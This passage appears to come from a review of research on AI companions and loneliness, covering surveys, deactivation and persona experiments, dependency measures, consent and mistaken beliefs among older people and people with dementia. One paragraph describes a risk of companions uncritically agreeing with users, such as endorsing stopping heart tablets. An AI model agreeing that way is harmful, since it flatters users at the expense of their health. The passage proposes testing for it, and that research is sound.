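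Users were less lonely than nonusers here, but selection could explain the difference. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones, which the researchers adjusted for, but they may also have been more outgoing. Anyone who had tried a companion, felt worse and given it up more than three months earlier would also count as a nonuser. If lonely people tend to seek out companions, that would make users lonelier than nonusers, so it cannot explain the result and could hide part of a real benefit.

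The survey's other main finding is one that lonely people seeking comfort could easily produce. Users rated four statements about emotional dependence, such as whether they found it hard to stop talking to the AI. Each extra point on this five-point scale went with 0.75 points more loneliness. To see how this could arise without any harm, imagine 100 users whose loneliness the companion does not affect at all. Half score 7 and half score 4. If 30 of the lonelier 50 depend on the companion but only 10 of the others do, the averages are:

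dependent users: (30 × 7 + 10 × 4) ÷ 40 = 6.25

other users: (20 × 7 + 40 × 4) ÷ 60 = 5

The dependent users are 1.25 points lonelier, although the companion has made nobody lonelier. There is some evidence that people turn to chatbots when they feel lonely. In the 12-month study *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, feeling less connected predicted more social use of chatbots later.

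Research on younger users is less encouraging about people with few ties. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues from the same group surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app that offers chatbots with invented personalities. They reached 439 of these users again about a year later, and the average age of those 439 was 29.

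In the second survey, respondents who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that chatbots displace human contact. But they asked about time spent with people only in that survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen. The link between chatbot use and wellbeing through time with people was also small. Use that was one standard deviation more intensive was associated with wellbeing only about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this link.

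### Experiments that take AI away or add it

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, or about 1 point on the 20-item UCLA scale if the standard deviation is 10. This group also reported more in-person contact. Its time spent socialising rose by more on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.077). The gap between the groups did widen significantly as the days passed.

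Some participants said they had asked people for things they would normally get from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. This is good evidence that even a general assistant can replace some human contact. It is weaker evidence about companions for older people, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. The participants were also American adults recruited online, not specifically older people.

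Dropout also weakens the result. About 14% of the 14-day group and 26% of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. An analysis that allowed for dropout gave similar estimates, but no such analysis can fully correct for people who left for unrecorded reasons.

In a four-week experiment, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text or voice and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Unusually, they measured loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence and compulsive use separately. By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. A loneliness scale alone would not have detected the drop in socialising.

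The chatbot may have caused neither change. Every group used one, so holidays or the time of year could explain both. Heavier users ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on the chatbot, but they had chosen how long to chat, so the extra use may not be the cause. Fang and colleagues also found that older participants tended to end up more dependent. The average age was 40, with a standard deviation of 11.6 years, so this finding mostly compares people in their thirties with people in their fifties and offers little evidence about people of 80.

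### Attachment and the end of a service

A chatbot's design can increase users' attachment to it without changing their loneliness. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a language model encouraged users to form a relationship with it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

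People using the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. As the novelty wore off, the warmer versions' lead in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The versions did not differ detectably on a combined score for loneliness and social connection (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10).

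Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. They estimate that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 given a warmer version instead of a colder one. "Dependency" is a strong word, since people can be sad to end a conversation without being harmed. Still, the pattern is an early warning that a loneliness score would not provide.

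The researchers measured behavior as well as self-reported feelings. At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Some were probably just being polite, but those who said goodbye had also reported much more sadness at parting.

Researchers often take the device away at the end of a companion trial, so they may cause the distress they need to measure. In a Canadian study described in *Living with a robot at home*, one care resident said after the robot was gone, "I have a friend and he left." The resident had also used it to see people on its screen, so he may have missed those people as much as the machine. Another resident, who had used the robot for video visits with family, didn't mind losing it because he could telephone them. In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, some older people expected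 to miss their robots.

Such accounts show that distress can happen, but not how common or lasting it is. Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, found only 14 studies of how people react when a companion is altered or lost. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress may be a normal response to the sudden loss of support, and partly a consumer protection issue. Trials could distinguish brief distress from lasting grief by asking participants about mood, sleep and longing for the companion a few days after its removal and again a month later.

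People with dementia need particular care here. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* describes strong attachments even to toys that cannot talk. Someone who forgets why her companion has gone may look for it every morning and may be unable to report this in a questionnaire a month later. A caregiver could instead count how often she asks for it.

### When a companion leads to more human contact

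AI companions might also increase contact between people. One could remind a man that it is his granddaughter's birthday and offer to call her. A woman with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) who has stopped speaking at family lunches because she loses track of what she is saying could practise a story with the companion first. In I-CONECT, regular conversation seemed to make people with MCI more likely to contact friends, though they were talking to human interviewers.

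In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, an automated classifier labelled about 15% of messages from the text version of the chatbot as suggesting social activities, but participants did not socialise more.

The argument for companions is strongest for people who have no human alternative, because a companion may not displace any human contact. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, adults without siblings discussed what a robot might do for an ageing parent. Some accepted it as company for a parent left alone after the other had died, although one thought it would help only "a little bit".

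Other findings support this argument. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which the link between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes a description of experiments in which companions reduced loneliness as much as contact with a person did. The student trial found the opposite over two weeks, and none of this shows what happens to an isolated 85-year-old over a year. But if a trial found that people with few ties became less lonely and lost no human contact, that would be a strong reason to offer them a companion. Researchers should therefore decide in advance to report results separately for people with many and few human contacts.

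### Measuring contact and dependence

Researchers have a well-established scale for human ties but nothing equivalent for dependence on AI in old age.

| Instrument | What it measures | Evidence in older people |
|---|---|---|
| Lubben Social Network Scale, six items | Relatives and friends to hear from, confide in and ask for help | Developed for and tested in older people living at home |
| Call and visit diary | Contacts as they happen | No standard version to validate |
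| Guangzhou dependence index, four items | Relying on AI to stay calm, distress without it, difficulty stopping | Answers agreed well among users aged 60 or over, but the index is not validated |
| Dependence scale used by Fang and colleagues | Distress at separation and feeling a need for the chatbot | Used in adults with an average age of 40 |
| Parting rating used by Kirk and colleagues | Sadness when conversations end | Used in a general sample of British adults |

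The Lubben scale is good at identifying isolated people but could miss a gradual loss of contact. It counts the relatives a person sees or hears from at least once a month, so a daughter who used to ring every day and now rings once a month still counts. Researchers should tell respondents not to count the AI companion among their friends.

A diary would show the change. It should record contacts that other people start as well as those the user starts, because relatives may be the ones who withdraw, as Clare did when her mother's companion seemed to be working. People forget to fill in diaries, so a short weekly telephone interview may work better for someone with MCI. Phone records can confirm the number of calls, but not whether the calls were social.

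Trials that use diaries also need to be large, because the number of contacts varies so much. Judging by the confidence interval in the Tokyo trial, detecting a loss of four contacts a month would take about 250 people per group.

Older people's answers to questions about dependence are harder to interpret. A man with failing sight who uses an AI companion to read his post may truthfully say that he could not manage without it. That practical reliance may be why he can live at home. It is more worrying if he misses meals because he cannot stop talking to the companion, or turns down an invitation so that he can stay with it. Before using dependence scales in a trial, researchers could interview older users to find out whether they take the questions to be about practical help.

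### Bad advice, consent and mistaken beliefs

Li and colleagues list uncritical agreement with users among the risks of companions. For example, a companion might agree that a woman should stop taking her heart tablets because they make her dizzy. Researchers could test for this before the trial by giving each software version the same 100 risky statements, such as "I've taken my tablets twice today", and asking a nurse to rate the replies. During the trial, they would still need to check a sample of real conversations and record falls, medication errors and hospital visits in both groups, because a dangerous reply does harm only if someone acts on it.

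Trials can also measure consent as an outcome. A person with dementia may understand a companion when she agrees to have one and forget a month later that it records what she says. Researchers could ask participants each month to explain in their own words what the device is, who can hear the recordings and how to turn it off, then report how many still understood each point. They should also record behaviour that suggests refusal, such as unplugging the device or covering it with a towel.

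Beliefs about AI can change within weeks, even in the general population. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with the warmer versions raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Most participants still did not think AI was conscious. People with dementia may make simpler and more dangerous mistakes, such as thinking the voice belongs to a woman in the next room who will come if they fall.

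Researchers could ask users directly whether they understand what the companion is, with questions such as "Is this a person or a machine?" and "If you fell, could it help you up?" Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of answering one such question correctly, but only about a 6% chance of getting four right. Users' behavior is also informative. A user who saves half her dinner for the companion has probably misunderstood what it is, whatever she tells an interviewer.

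Correcting a harmless mistaken belief can do harm. If Ruth thinks her companion is an old friend, telling her every evening that it is a machine may upset her each time. Researchers should therefore record distress and risky behaviour alongside the belief. People on a waiting list have no companion to be mistaken about, so it is more useful to compare two versions, one with a human name and an invented life story and the other with a plain voice that regularly mentions it is a machine. If both relieved loneliness equally but fewer users of the plain version expected it to lift them after a fall, the plain version would be better to offer.
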